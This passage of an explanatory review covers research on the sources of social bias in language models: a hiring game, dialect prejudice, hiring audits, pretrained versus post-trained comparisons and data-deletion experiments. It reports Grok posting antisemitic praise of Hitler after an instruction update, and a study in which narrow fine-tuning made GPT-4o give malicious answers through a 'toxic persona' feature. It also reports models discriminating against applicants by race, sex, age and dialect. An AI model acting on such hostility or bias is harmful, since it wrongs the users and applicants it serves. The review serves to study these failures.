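Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, and ten random jobs are rarely spread evenly. The human figure comes from an earlier experiment with American adults, described in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*. Those participants also segregated the villages, and afterwards described some groups as more competent or more caring than others.

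Newer and larger models segregated more than older and smaller ones in all six model families that Wu and colleagues compared. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. The models that did best on BBQ, a standard test of bias in single questions, tended to do worst in the hiring game. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models learn more from earlier results, so they are quicker to generalize from a few successes. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the experiment can't show whether the trend has continued.

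The villages' names could have suggested certain jobs from the start. To check, Wu and colleagues gave the models 400 separate vacancies with no earlier results to learn from, and calculated the index for all the choices together. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. They describe this as well below the random baseline, but that baseline, 0.25, is for 40 choices. With 400 choices spread evenly over the groups, random assignment would score about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.23 when answering directly, may have had some initial preferences, but these can't explain most of its later score of 1.79. In most models, the same village also ended up with quite different jobs from one run to the next.

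### Why early successes are hard to unlearn

The hiring game is an example of the exploration–exploitation trade-off, a classic problem in decision theory. A decision-maker can exploit what has worked so far or explore an alternative that may be better. Exploring risks a worse result now but provides information for later choices. A manager who has had one good Tufa lawyer can fill the next vacancy with another Tufa or hire an Aima to learn how Aima lawyers perform.

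A simple rule shows how quickly a choice can become fixed. Suppose the model begins by assuming that any group has a 50% chance of success at legal jobs. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures with a group, it estimates that group's chance as

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

and it keeps hiring from the group as long as the estimate stays above the 50% it assumes for untried groups. One success raises the estimate to 67%. The model will switch only if failures catch up with successes. When the true chance of success is 90%, the first hire succeeds nine times out of ten, and after that, failures ever catch up with probability 0.1/0.9, or one in nine. The model therefore stays with the first group it tries 0.9 × 8/9 = 80% of the time, however long the game lasts.

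If the first choice in each class of job is arbitrary, this rule can produce a segregated town without any difference in ability. It also produces no data on how the other applicants would have done, so the model lacks the evidence that would correct it. This harms the applicants but doesn't lower the model's score, since any set of choices produces 36 successes out of 40 on average.

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, had proposed this explanation for human stereotypes. Older explanations point to loyalty to one's own group, faulty reasoning or real differences between groups. In their account, a decision-maker can form a false impression from a few arbitrary encounters even without any of these. Wu and colleagues mention police patrols as a real example, since officers who return to the areas where they made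 arrests will make more arrests there and learn little about crime elsewhere.

In another version of the game, the groups did differ. Each had a 90% chance of success in one class of job and chances of 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time after 40 rounds and 26.2% after 80, barely better than guessing. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to explore, but the test would be nearly impossible for anyone. A consultant who divided 80 rounds evenly would see each group five times in each class of job, far too few to distinguish 90% from 85%.

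### Which remedies reduced segregation

Wu and colleagues first tried changing how the models produced their answers. Asking them to reason before answering usually reduced segregation slightly, but often by no more than chance would explain. Raising the temperature to 1.5, which makes a model's choices more random, had a statistically significant effect on only one of four models, whose index was still 0.91.

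Making success rarer worked better. When every applicant had a 10% chance of success instead of 90%, the models tried more alternatives. This fits the simple rule above, since the first hire usually fails and the model moves on. But the effect was uneven. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 when it reasoned first and 1.23 when it answered directly. Employers also can't make their staff fail more often to get a fairer allocation, and the benefit shrank at more realistic success rates. GPT-4o's assignments were close to random at 10%. When each job instead had GPT-4o's own estimate of a realistic success rate, from 6% to 87%, the model's index rose again to 0.60 or 0.82, depending on whether it reasoned first.

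Extra information about the applicants also helped. Wu and colleagues tested this in a different setting, where models assigned refugees from four small ethnic groups to Canadian cities. Stating each refugee's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, while stating hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. This is encouraging for real hiring, where applicants submit CVs. But the index measured segregation only by ethnic group, so a model that started sending all the older refugees to one region could score as fairer while becoming more biased by age.

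Appeals to fairness had mixed results. Wu and colleagues told the models to be fair, described equality as one of the assistant's values, or said that the town valued diversity. None of these worked as well as paying for variety. In that version, the mayor added a bonus to each hire:

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{1}{1+n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of earlier hires from the same village for the same class of job. The first such hire earned an extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. With this bonus, nearly all the models spread jobs more evenly than random assignment would, and more evenly than people offered the same bonus. Gemini was again the exception.

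The bonus rewards almost exactly what the index measures, so its success mainly shows that models optimize for the goals they are given. The bonus also reduced the number of successful hires in a version of the game where the groups really did differ, with each village suited to one class of job. An employer would need to know whether the groups differ before deciding to use the bonus, and a model doesn't learn this unless it explores.

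### Bias in groups of agents

Bias can also form when models interact. In a study published in *Science Advances*, groups of language-model agents played a naming game, in which players try to agree on a name for something through repeated interactions. Neuroscience News' *AI's Spontaneously Develop Social Norms Like Humans* reports that the groups developed common conventions without any central rule, and that their interactions produced biases the individual agents did not have. Small groups of committed agents could also shift a whole population towards a new convention.

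Bias here means that a population favours one convention over others, which needn't disadvantage anyone. The result matters more for testing, because a developer who examines one agent at a time and finds no preference can't assume that many copies working together will have none.

### Invented groups and real ones

The hiring game shows that a model can become biased about a group without being trained on any text about it, but its biases about real groups may have started differently. Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the villages with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and using jobs that Americans stereotypically associate with each group, such as software engineer for Asian applicants and landscaper for Hispanic ones.

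GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again segregated the applicants, with index values from 1.21 to 1.52. But the jobs assigned to each real group changed less from one run to the next than those assigned to the invented villages. On a scale where 0 means no change, the average was between 0.14 and 0.30 for real groups, compared with 0.52 for the leading models with the villages. The models mostly assigned the same groups to the same jobs each time. This suggests that the associations came from training, because early luck should have made the jobs vary as much as they did for the villages.

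The pretrained models that Yahia and colleagues tested also preferred stereotyped sentences before anyone asked them to hire or to learn from the results of their own choices. Exploration may have helped create the human stereotypes that such models learn from text, as Bai and colleagues' theory would allow, but no experiment here shows that an existing racial or age stereotype began with a few hires that happened to turn out well.

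## How post-training and instructions hide, change or reverse bias

Few people use a pretrained model directly. Most use an assistant that its developer has trained further on example answers and feedback, and that receives the company's instructions before the user's question. Each of these steps can weaken an association from pretraining, leave it intact or reverse it. So even if web content fully explains the bias of a pretrained model, it isn't enough to predict how the finished assistant will treat people.

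### What later training can change

Training on example answers works like pretraining, but with much less text, chosen more carefully. The model learns to predict the words of good replies, which rarely contain slurs, so it learns to give slurs a low probability in an assistant's replies. In feedback training, people or programs compare the model's own answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. System instructions are text that a company places before the user's message. They don't change the model's parameters, but they influence the output as any earlier text would.

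Feedback training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ becomes

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score that the feedback gives the answer, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a pretrained model has to guess the job of a tweet's author. It answers "cook" 60% of the time, "professor" 30% of the time, and with an insult 10% of the time. If raters score the insult five points below the two jobs and $\beta$ is 1, insults fall to 0.07% of answers. But "cook" remains twice as likely as "professor", because the raters had no reason to score them differently. If they gave "professor" one extra point, it would become the more common answer.

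Real models also generalise from answers raters saw to answers they didn't see, so their results fit the formula less neatly. But the formula still shows how the same training can remove open hostility, preserve a polite stereotype and reverse a third association.

### Open racism and dialect prejudice

Prejudice against a dialect seems to have survived feedback training. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which people judge recordings of speakers in two dialects. They gave tweets in African American English, and the same tweets reworded in standard American English, to 12 versions of five language models. For example, "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race, and the researchers compared how likely the models were to link the writer to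 particular adjectives, jobs and verdicts.

GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated African American English with "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", three of the adjectives that Americans most often chose for African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. When a tweet was the only evidence in an imaginary trial, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in the dialect and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases when the defendant wrote in the dialect and 22.8% when the defendant wrote in standard English. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard English can't fully explain it.

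Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it, with GPT-3.5. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically clear, while the one in the second could easily be chance. But the experiment used only nine prompts per model, so it could have missed a moderate improvement, and OpenAI may have changed more than the feedback between the two models. *Aligning to What?* (2025) reports a more controlled test, in which Llama 3 and Mistral 7B underwent preference training with several feedback datasets. Most of the dialect bias from pretraining persisted, even after three passes through one of the datasets.

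Hofmann and colleagues say this happens because developers use filters and feedback to target open racism, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. Feedback may even penalise African American Language. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, often score it lower than mainstream English.

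The prejudice could still come from harmful content. Hofmann and colleagues point to web pages that mock the dialect, but they didn't retrain a model without such pages. The shortage of text by native speakers and the large share of lyrics and imitations that Deas and colleagues found in C4 could also have contributed. The size of the effect in practice is hard to judge from the verdicts, because no court would decide a case on a tweet alone, and a model with other evidence might rely less on dialect.

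### Models that pass explicit tests

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split for many other stereotypes. On 98% of ambiguous questions from BBQ, the bias test mentioned with the hiring game, GPT-4 correctly answered that it didn't have enough information. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other assistants lists of words and asked them to label each word with one of two groups, such as "Ben" or "Julia" for words about careers or families.

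The score is the share of words labelled according to the stereotype in one list, plus the same share in the other, minus 1. If a model assigned six of seven career words to Ben and five of seven family words to Julia, the score would be 0.86 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.57. Random labelling would score 0 on average. In one example, GPT-4 attached "black" to all eight unpleasant words and "white" to all eight pleasant ones, which gives the maximum score of 1. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, including negative associations with age.

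They also tested decisions. In one test, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommended which should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. It more often recommended the White candidate for the executive job. Other decisions disadvantaged older managers and people with disabilities but favored gay candidates. The decisions were less biased than the word associations.

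The two kinds of test differ in the answers they allow, as well as in how openly they test for prejudice. BBQ accepts "not enough information", while the word test requires a group label every time. A model that has learned to take the neutral option will pass BBQ but must choose by some other preference in the word test. Part of the result for race may also come from colour words, since "black" and "dark" have unpleasant meanings unrelated to people. African names produced a weaker association than the word "black" did.

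Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on newer models in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), using 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. They compared direct answers with answers that followed written reasoning.

| Model family | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
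| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning reduced the score by more than two-thirds in the first two families and barely changed it in the others. It didn't similarly reduce associations with neutral words such as "cause", which often appears near unpleasant words. This suggests that reasoning lets some models apply what post-training taught them about stereotypes, instead of weakening word associations in general. The GPT comparison is less certain because it uses two different models. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

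Hidden bias can appear to grow as models improve. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) had models invent characters from different groups and then decide for them, for example whether to leave home before a flood. They measured bias as the largest difference between groups in the share of characters making a given choice. The average gap rose from 7 percentage points in GPT-3 to 55 in GPT-4o, while the gap on direct questions about the groups fell from 81 to 8. But GPT-3's characters mostly behaved alike whatever their description, so its low score may reflect a failure to follow the story. The test also measures how a model portrays groups, which may differ from how it treats a user or an applicant.

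Post-training reduces some kinds of bias. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences such as "We are". Completions from nearly all the pretrained models favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but this was true of only some of the post-trained models. The improvement may depend on whether the wording sounds harmful. Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, found that 12 assistants recognised a biased answer more often when the question was negative, such as who was uncomfortable using a phone, than when it was not, such as who was helping the other person learn. They suggest that safety training may have caused the difference.

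### Assistants that favour women and Black applicants

Hiring audits test models on applications with the same qualifications but different signs of race or sex, usually names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used about 6,000 real American job postings and asked 14 models whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details about the employer, such as its location and culture. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports scores for Japanese résumés from five models.

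Other audits found different results. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models for salary estimates for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on decisions about hiring, loans and emergency patients.

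| Audit | Model's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 from 2023 | Yes or no to an interview | White names +2.1 percentage points, men +1.9 |
| Gao and colleagues, models from 2024 on | Yes or no to an interview | Black names up to +3.0 points, women up to +5.8 |
| Karvonen and Marks | Yes or no, with details about the employer | Black and female applicants up to +12 points |
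| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Score for a Japanese résumé | Women +0.22 standard deviations |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Men +1.0% to +2.8% |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rating from 1 to 5 | Black names +0.05, not clear after correction for multiple tests |

The reversal in the first two rows involves models from several companies. Of the 13 models from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black names and none favoured White ones. But the earlier pattern comes from GPT-3.5 alone, which had already gone through feedback training. The audit therefore shows that assistants differ, but not which change in training caused the difference.

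Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias until they added details about the employer or told the models to accept only the top 10% of applicants. The bias then appeared even though every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, and the models' written reasoning didn't reveal it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that, across six models and three tasks, all 22 gender biases it detected favoured women and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities.

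### Audits that find the opposite, or almost nothing

Every model in Keita and colleagues' audit gave higher salary estimates for the male versions of the résumés, but the two versions differed in more than sex. The female version might describe an "understanding" people manager, and the male version a "technical" lead. On 300 résumés with the same descriptions in both versions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in four of eight combinations of model and recruiter role. Where this effect was statistically clear, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the full gap.

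Estimating a salary and deciding whom to interview are also different tasks. A model can predict that an employer will pay a woman less, as many do, and still recommend interviewing her. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that in one study by Nghiem and colleagues, models favoured some groups when choosing applicants but gave those same groups lower salaries.

The wording of a job advertisement can also act as an instruction, even if it never mentions sex or race. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six open models and found that advertisements in assertive, stereotypically masculine language lowered women's scores. Language that hinted at excluding outsiders had a large effect, lowering the scores of non-White applicants.

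Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear effect of names in any of 36 planned comparisons. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured. Asked what an obvious audit was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Recognising a test could suppress bias, but the disguised audits, which the models rarely recognised, showed no clear effect either. The study used only 12 profiles for each type of decision and signalled groups only through names, so it doesn't rule out bias based on dialect or age. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports stronger dialect bias when a model compares two texts than when it rates them separately.

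### The same models before and after post-training

A bias in favour of Black applicants is hard to explain by racist web pages. Human employers discriminate against Black applicants, and a model that had absorbed the prejudice in its training data would do the same. Post-training is an obvious possible cause, because developers use it to discourage discrimination and may overcorrect. Testing this requires comparing a pretrained model with the assistant made from it.

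*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) made ten such comparisons with applicant profiles for 177 occupations. The table shows how much more or less often each group succeeded than equally qualified people outside it. The employer figures come from earlier experiments with real applications, and the model figures are calculated from the reported changes.

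| Group | Human employers | Pretrained models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +4% | +3% | +13% |
| Black applicants | −32% | +2% | +10% |
| Disabled applicants | −41% | −3% | −8% |

Wang and colleagues describe the changes as increases of 396% for women, 413% for Black applicants and 152% for the disability penalty. These percentages are large mainly because the original effects were tiny. The pretrained models also hardly responded to qualifications, so they may not have been able to do the task properly.

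Post-training made qualifications count roughly 3.4 to 4.5 times as much. If the effects of sex and race had grown only by the same factor, the assistants would still have favoured women by about 9% to 12% and Black applicants by about 6% to 9%. Most of the increase in these effects could therefore come from the models getting better at turning any preference into a decision. The disability penalty grew less than the weight of qualifications.

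The comparison supports the view that post-training is the main cause of the size of these effects, but not clearly of their direction, since the pretrained models already leaned slightly towards women and Black applicants. Their training data may have included text from earlier assistants or statements about diversity in hiring. If that text caused the lean, the source would be web content, though not hostile content.

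Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model, by examining 110,295 safety examples. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. Examples that argued for a group's equality were 40% less common for disability than for race. This could explain why disabled applicants didn't benefit, but nobody has balanced the examples and retrained the model to check.

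### A penalty for older applicants

Post-training shifted age bias in the opposite direction from race and sex bias. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also compared ten pretrained models with their post-trained versions, all from 2025 or later. Each model chose between two applicants for a job. The researchers varied one applicant's name to signal race and sex, and the graduation date to signal an age below 35 or above 45. Post-training lowered the callback rate of older applicants by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, and the shift occurred in eight of the ten models.

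Bone and colleagues could narrow down the source of the penalty against older applicants in the Olmo models because the developers published copies from each training stage. The penalty grew during training on example answers, the stage that also most improved the models' ability to match applicants' qualifications to jobs. One possible reason is that the older applicants had graduated decades earlier but had the same work history as the younger ones, which a more capable model may have treated as a sign of a stalled career. In Guilbeault's ChatGPT experiment, by contrast, older applicants scored higher, but their résumés could also list more experience.

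A small penalty matters more if every employer's model applies it. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made the models' decisions more alike, and the share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, and age accounted for most of the difference.

Other measures hardly change in post-training. Yahia and colleagues found that models' scores for preferring stereotyped sentences stayed nearly the same. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, or training on example answers, generally made models' output more expert but left the order of demographic groups much the same. Differences in reading level by age and education grew. A developer who checks only one of these measures could conclude that post-training has no effect on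 bias or a large one.

### Other explanations for the reversal

A model may infer more from the same qualifications when it believes that an applicant faced obstacles. If people expect discrimination against Black engineers, for example, a Black engineer with an impressive career may look more able than a White one with the same career. Consistent with this explanation, Wang and colleagues found that models gave women, Black applicants and disabled applicants more credit for the same general skills. The models also penalised all three groups more when work experience was missing, which a simple rule of favouring minorities would not produce. Ordinary text about discrimination could teach a model to make both inferences, though post-training strengthened them.

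The employer's text could also contribute, because company pages may mention a commitment to diversity and a model may treat it as a request. But Karvonen and Marks found bias even when the added text only told the model to be highly selective, so diversity statements can't explain all of it. The possibility that the models recognized the test is a weaker explanation for these results, because the bias appeared when the prompts became more realistic.

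*Biases in the Blind Spot* proposes another check, which is whether models favour women as much in jobs that people associate with men as in jobs they associate with women. Wang and colleagues found that the female advantage increased with an occupation's wages. If the models were following pretraining stereotypes that link men with high-status work, the advantage should shrink as wages rise.

### Separating the two sources by retraining

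Older experiments with classifiers show that data used after pretraining can strongly affect bias. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise occupations in biographies and toxicity in online comments. Reducing the pretrained model's bias beforehand did little to make the classifiers fairer. Bias in the fine-tuning data was a better predictor of how unequally they treated different groups. But rebalancing how often groups and labels appeared together in that data didn't solve the problem either, so pretraining still had some influence.

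Sivakumar and colleagues found that bias carried over almost unchanged when they only reworded the question. This is compatible with the classifier result, because rewording doesn't change the model's parameters, while training a classifier adjusts them using many labelled examples of one task. General assistants fall somewhere in between, since their post-training covers thousands of tasks but may include few examples about hiring or older people.

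In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether pretraining or post-training matters more to a model's biases. They trained each pretrained model on its own set of example answers and, separately, on another model's set. Similar biases in the two versions of a model would mean that pretraining matters more, while similar biases in different models trained on the same answers would mean that post-training does. Across more than 30 cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement), models with the same pretraining were more alike.

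Social bias may behave differently from cognitive bias, because developers train assistants not to discriminate but have less reason to train them against most cognitive biases. Repeating the swap with hiring decisions would show whether the preference for Black or female applicants comes from the pretrained model or the example answers.

### Grok's posts in July 2025

Instructions can change a model's behaviour much faster than retraining can. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on X. Major news outlets reported that its posts praised Hitler and that it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model.

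xAI said the update was active for 16 hours and made Grok vulnerable to extremist views in X users' posts. The restored instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so it could imitate a hostile post in its reply.

xAI had an interest in blaming a temporary mistake, and outsiders couldn't repeat the incident with the same code and model. But the sudden change is difficult to explain by pretraining alone, since the amount of antisemitic text in a model's training data doesn't change from one day to the next. Pretraining probably still mattered, because a model needs to have learned antisemitic ideas somewhere to elaborate on them. On xAI's account, the instructions and retrieved posts determined when those ideas came out.

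### Harmful text as a character

OpenAI research suggests how a model can contain harmful material without expressing it in most conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on wrong answers in one narrow field, such as health advice. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find out why, the researchers separated the model's internal numerical values into recurring patterns and compared how strong each pattern was before and after the training.

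One pattern, which the researchers called a "toxic persona", had the strongest influence. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding the pattern to the original model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the retrained model reduced them. Training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour.

In this account, harmful text teaches the model a character that later training or a prompt can bring out, whereas under the overrepresentation claim it biases every answer in proportion to its frequency. The character's share of the corpus then matters less, as long as the model has seen enough examples to learn it. This could explain how a model trained on data with under 1% hateful pages can write fluent hate in one conversation and none in the next thousand. However, the experiments measured malicious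 behaviour in general, so they don't show that the same pattern makes a model penalise an older applicant or associate a dialect with crime.

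## Experiments that remove harmful data or trace a bias to its documents

Counting hostile text and comparing the count with a model's output can show only a correlation. To find a cause, researchers run ablations, in which they change one part of training, retrain the model and measure its bias again. If a single explanation accounted for all of a model's bias, ablations should turn out roughly as follows.

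| Explanation | Delete harmful text | Balance mentions of groups | Change the learning procedure | Change only post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | Large fall in bias | Fall, if the insults become balanced too | Little change | May hide the bias |
| Ordinary text | Little change | Large fall | Little change | May hide the bias |
| Missing voices | Little change, or a rise if the group's own text disappears too | Little change, since swapping names adds no new writers | Little change | May hide the bias |
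| Learning procedure | Little change | Fall, if there is less imbalance to exaggerate | Large change | May hide the bias |
| Post-training | Little change | Little change | Little change | Large change |
| The model's own choices while it acts | Little change | Little change | Fall, if the model explores more | Fall, if training rewards exploration |

Most biases probably have several causes, so real results should fall between these extremes. The pruning experiments and the comparisons of assistants with their pretrained versions tested the last two columns. Testing the first two usually requires retraining a model on altered data, which is expensive.

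### Why deletion needs a control

Deleting harmful text also makes the corpus smaller, and a model that learns less language tends to learn fewer stereotypes. Trhlik and colleagues measured bias and language ability in 9 small models and 16 standard ones. The two scores correlated at 0.83 among the small models and 0.75 among the standard ones. Deleting any text could therefore lower a bias score by making the model worse at language.

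A control experiment deletes the same amount of harmless text. If $B$ is the bias score after retraining, the part of the change that comes from the harmful text is

$$B_{\text{harmless text deleted}} - B_{\text{harmful text deleted}}$$

Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 60% of pairs, but in 56% when trained without the harmful text and 59% when trained without the harmless text. Three points of the four-point fall are then due to the removed text being harmful, and one point is due to training on less text.

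### Deleting toxic sentences from a small corpus

Trhlik's team ran this experiment, with the control, in a study published in January 2026. Training a model like BERT takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor, so they used a smaller related model that takes about 30. They trained it on BabyLM, a corpus of 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has heard. The text includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles.

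Two classifiers flagged 3.39% of the sentences, 3.12% as toxic and 0.55% as hate speech, with some flagged as both. The researchers read 200 of the flagged sentences and found that the vast majority were toxic. Some contained racist slurs, even though the corpus focuses on children.

They then trained the same type of model on several altered versions of the corpus. They measured bias as the average of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores, and language ability as the average of three tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. They compared the models after the same number of training steps, so a longer corpus didn't mean more training.

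| Change to the corpus | Bias | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every toxic or hateful sentence | Clear fall | Slight fall |
| Delete as many harmless sentences | Less of a fall | Same slight fall |
| Have a language model rewrite the toxic sentences | Slight fall | Slight gain |
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word | Clear fall | Slower at first, then almost normal |
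| Add copies of as many random sentences | Slight fall | Similar to gender swapping |
| Change gender or race at random throughout the corpus | Larger fall than gender swapping | Slight gain |

Comparing the first two rows gives the most direct evidence that harmful text causes bias. The two deletions hurt language ability equally, but deleting the toxic sentences reduced bias more. The tests measured preferences for stereotypes rather than how often the model produced slurs, so toxic text affected more than the model's use of offensive language. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that ordinary text supplies all the stereotypes. But the study only graphs the changes and doesn't state their size, so it doesn't establish what share of the bias came from the toxic sentences.

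It also doesn't establish which toxic sentences mattered. At least 84% of the deleted sentences were toxic but not classed as hate speech, and one of the published examples is about people who look like "morons", an insult that isn't aimed at any group the bias tests cover. Deleting only the 0.55% that the classifier labeled as hate speech would be a better test of harmful content in the narrow sense.

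The control could also be stricter. The toxic deletion removed roughly 200,000 sentences, judging by the size of the corpus and the average sentence length. If 20% of them mentioned women or a minority, but only 5% of the harmless sentences deleted in the control did, the toxic deletion would have removed 40,000 sentences mentioning these groups and the control 10,000. The model might then show weaker stereotypes partly because it had read less about the groups. To rule this out, a control should delete harmless sentences that mention the same groups as often as the toxic ones do.

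### Why polite rewriting changed so little

Trhlik's team had Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger language model, rewrite the toxic sentences, then discarded the few it couldn't clean up. If hostile wording were the problem, this should have worked about as well as deleting the sentences, but the bias fell surprisingly little. The researchers suggest that the rewriting may have brought Llama's own style and biases into the corpus.

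Another possible reason is that they told Llama to make each line neither toxic nor hateful "without changing its meaning". If the original sentence crudely insults women's driving, a faithful polite version still describes women as bad drivers. The words for women and for bad driving still appear together, so a model can learn the same association. On this account, models learned stereotypes from toxic text the same way they do from ordinary text, by learning which words appear together, and the insults themselves added little.

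A third possibility is that better language ability offset some of the benefit. The rewritten corpus produced a slightly more capable model, and more capable models in the study tended to be more biased.

Two further experiments could separate these explanations. In the first, Llama would rewrite harmless sentences, to show whether its style adds bias by itself. In the second, it would remove the stereotype from each toxic sentence but keep the subject, to show whether the meaning mattered more than the tone. If these edits reduced bias about as much as deletion did, developers could remove a stereotype without losing the text that contains it.

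### Balancing the mentions of men and women

Words for men were twice as common as words for women in the BabyLM corpus (2.07% of words against 1.03%). Researchers balanced them by adding a gender-reversed copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger. For example, they would add "The nurse finished his shift" to a corpus containing "The nurse finished her shift". The model trained on the balanced corpus didn't show the steady growth in bias that they saw with the original. Duplicating random sentences had only a small effect, so the larger size of the corpus doesn't explain the result.

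The last method in the table used a language model that Qian and colleagues developed in 2022 to replace references to people instead of adding copies. For example, it turned a girl called Catherine into a boy called Cameron and changed "she" to "he". It altered 84.9% of the passages, nearly always by changing gender. It changed race in only 5.9% of the passages. Trhlik's team suggests that it worked better than gender swapping because it covered more traits and made the text more varied.

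These results support the ordinary-text explanation, since most of the changed sentences were harmless. But swapping also turns an insult about women into an insult about men, so the same results could occur if hostile sentences were the main source of bias. Swapping words only in the harmless sentences would distinguish between the two explanations.

The researchers left out changes of age because the language model made more mistakes with them. The deletion experiment doesn't show the effect on age bias, because its results combine all types of bias in one score. So it is unclear whether either method would make a model less ageist.

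### How far the small-model results extend

Trhlik's team argues that small models are a reasonable substitute for BERT. They applied several methods of reducing bias to both, and the resulting shifts in bias and language ability in the small models had a canonical correlation of 0.98 with those in BERT. Canonical correlation weights the two scores to make the agreement as strong as possible, so with only about eight methods to compare, it could be fairly high by chance, although 0.98 is still impressive.

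Similarity to BERT is also weaker evidence about current assistants. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much text as the BabyLM model. A corpus of that size may contain so many polite examples of a stereotype that a model would learn it even without the hostile ones. The researchers recommend using small models to find promising methods, then testing them on larger models.

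The small models are too weak for tests such as comparing job applicants, so the experiments measure only associations. The researchers repeated only the gender-swapping experiment with different random seeds. Scores can differ by several points even between models trained on identical text, as the ten Pythia models showed, so a few more runs of the experiment that deleted toxic text, and of its control, would make the result much more convincing.

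### Removing hostility and praise from partisan tweets

An experiment on political hostility suggests that friendly text can also contribute to bias. Hu and colleagues tested how models complete "We are" and "They are", then trained existing models further on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. Hostility, measured as the odds of a negative "They are" sentence divided by the odds of a negative "We are" sentence, rose from about 1.8 to 6.5. Favouritism, measured as the odds of a positive "We are" sentence divided by the odds of a positive "They are" sentence, rose from about 1.9 to 4.6.

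They then trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on seven versions of the tweets. One was complete, and the other six lacked half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both. Removing half changed the biases only slightly. Removing all of either type reduced the biases further, and removing all of both brought them back to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it.

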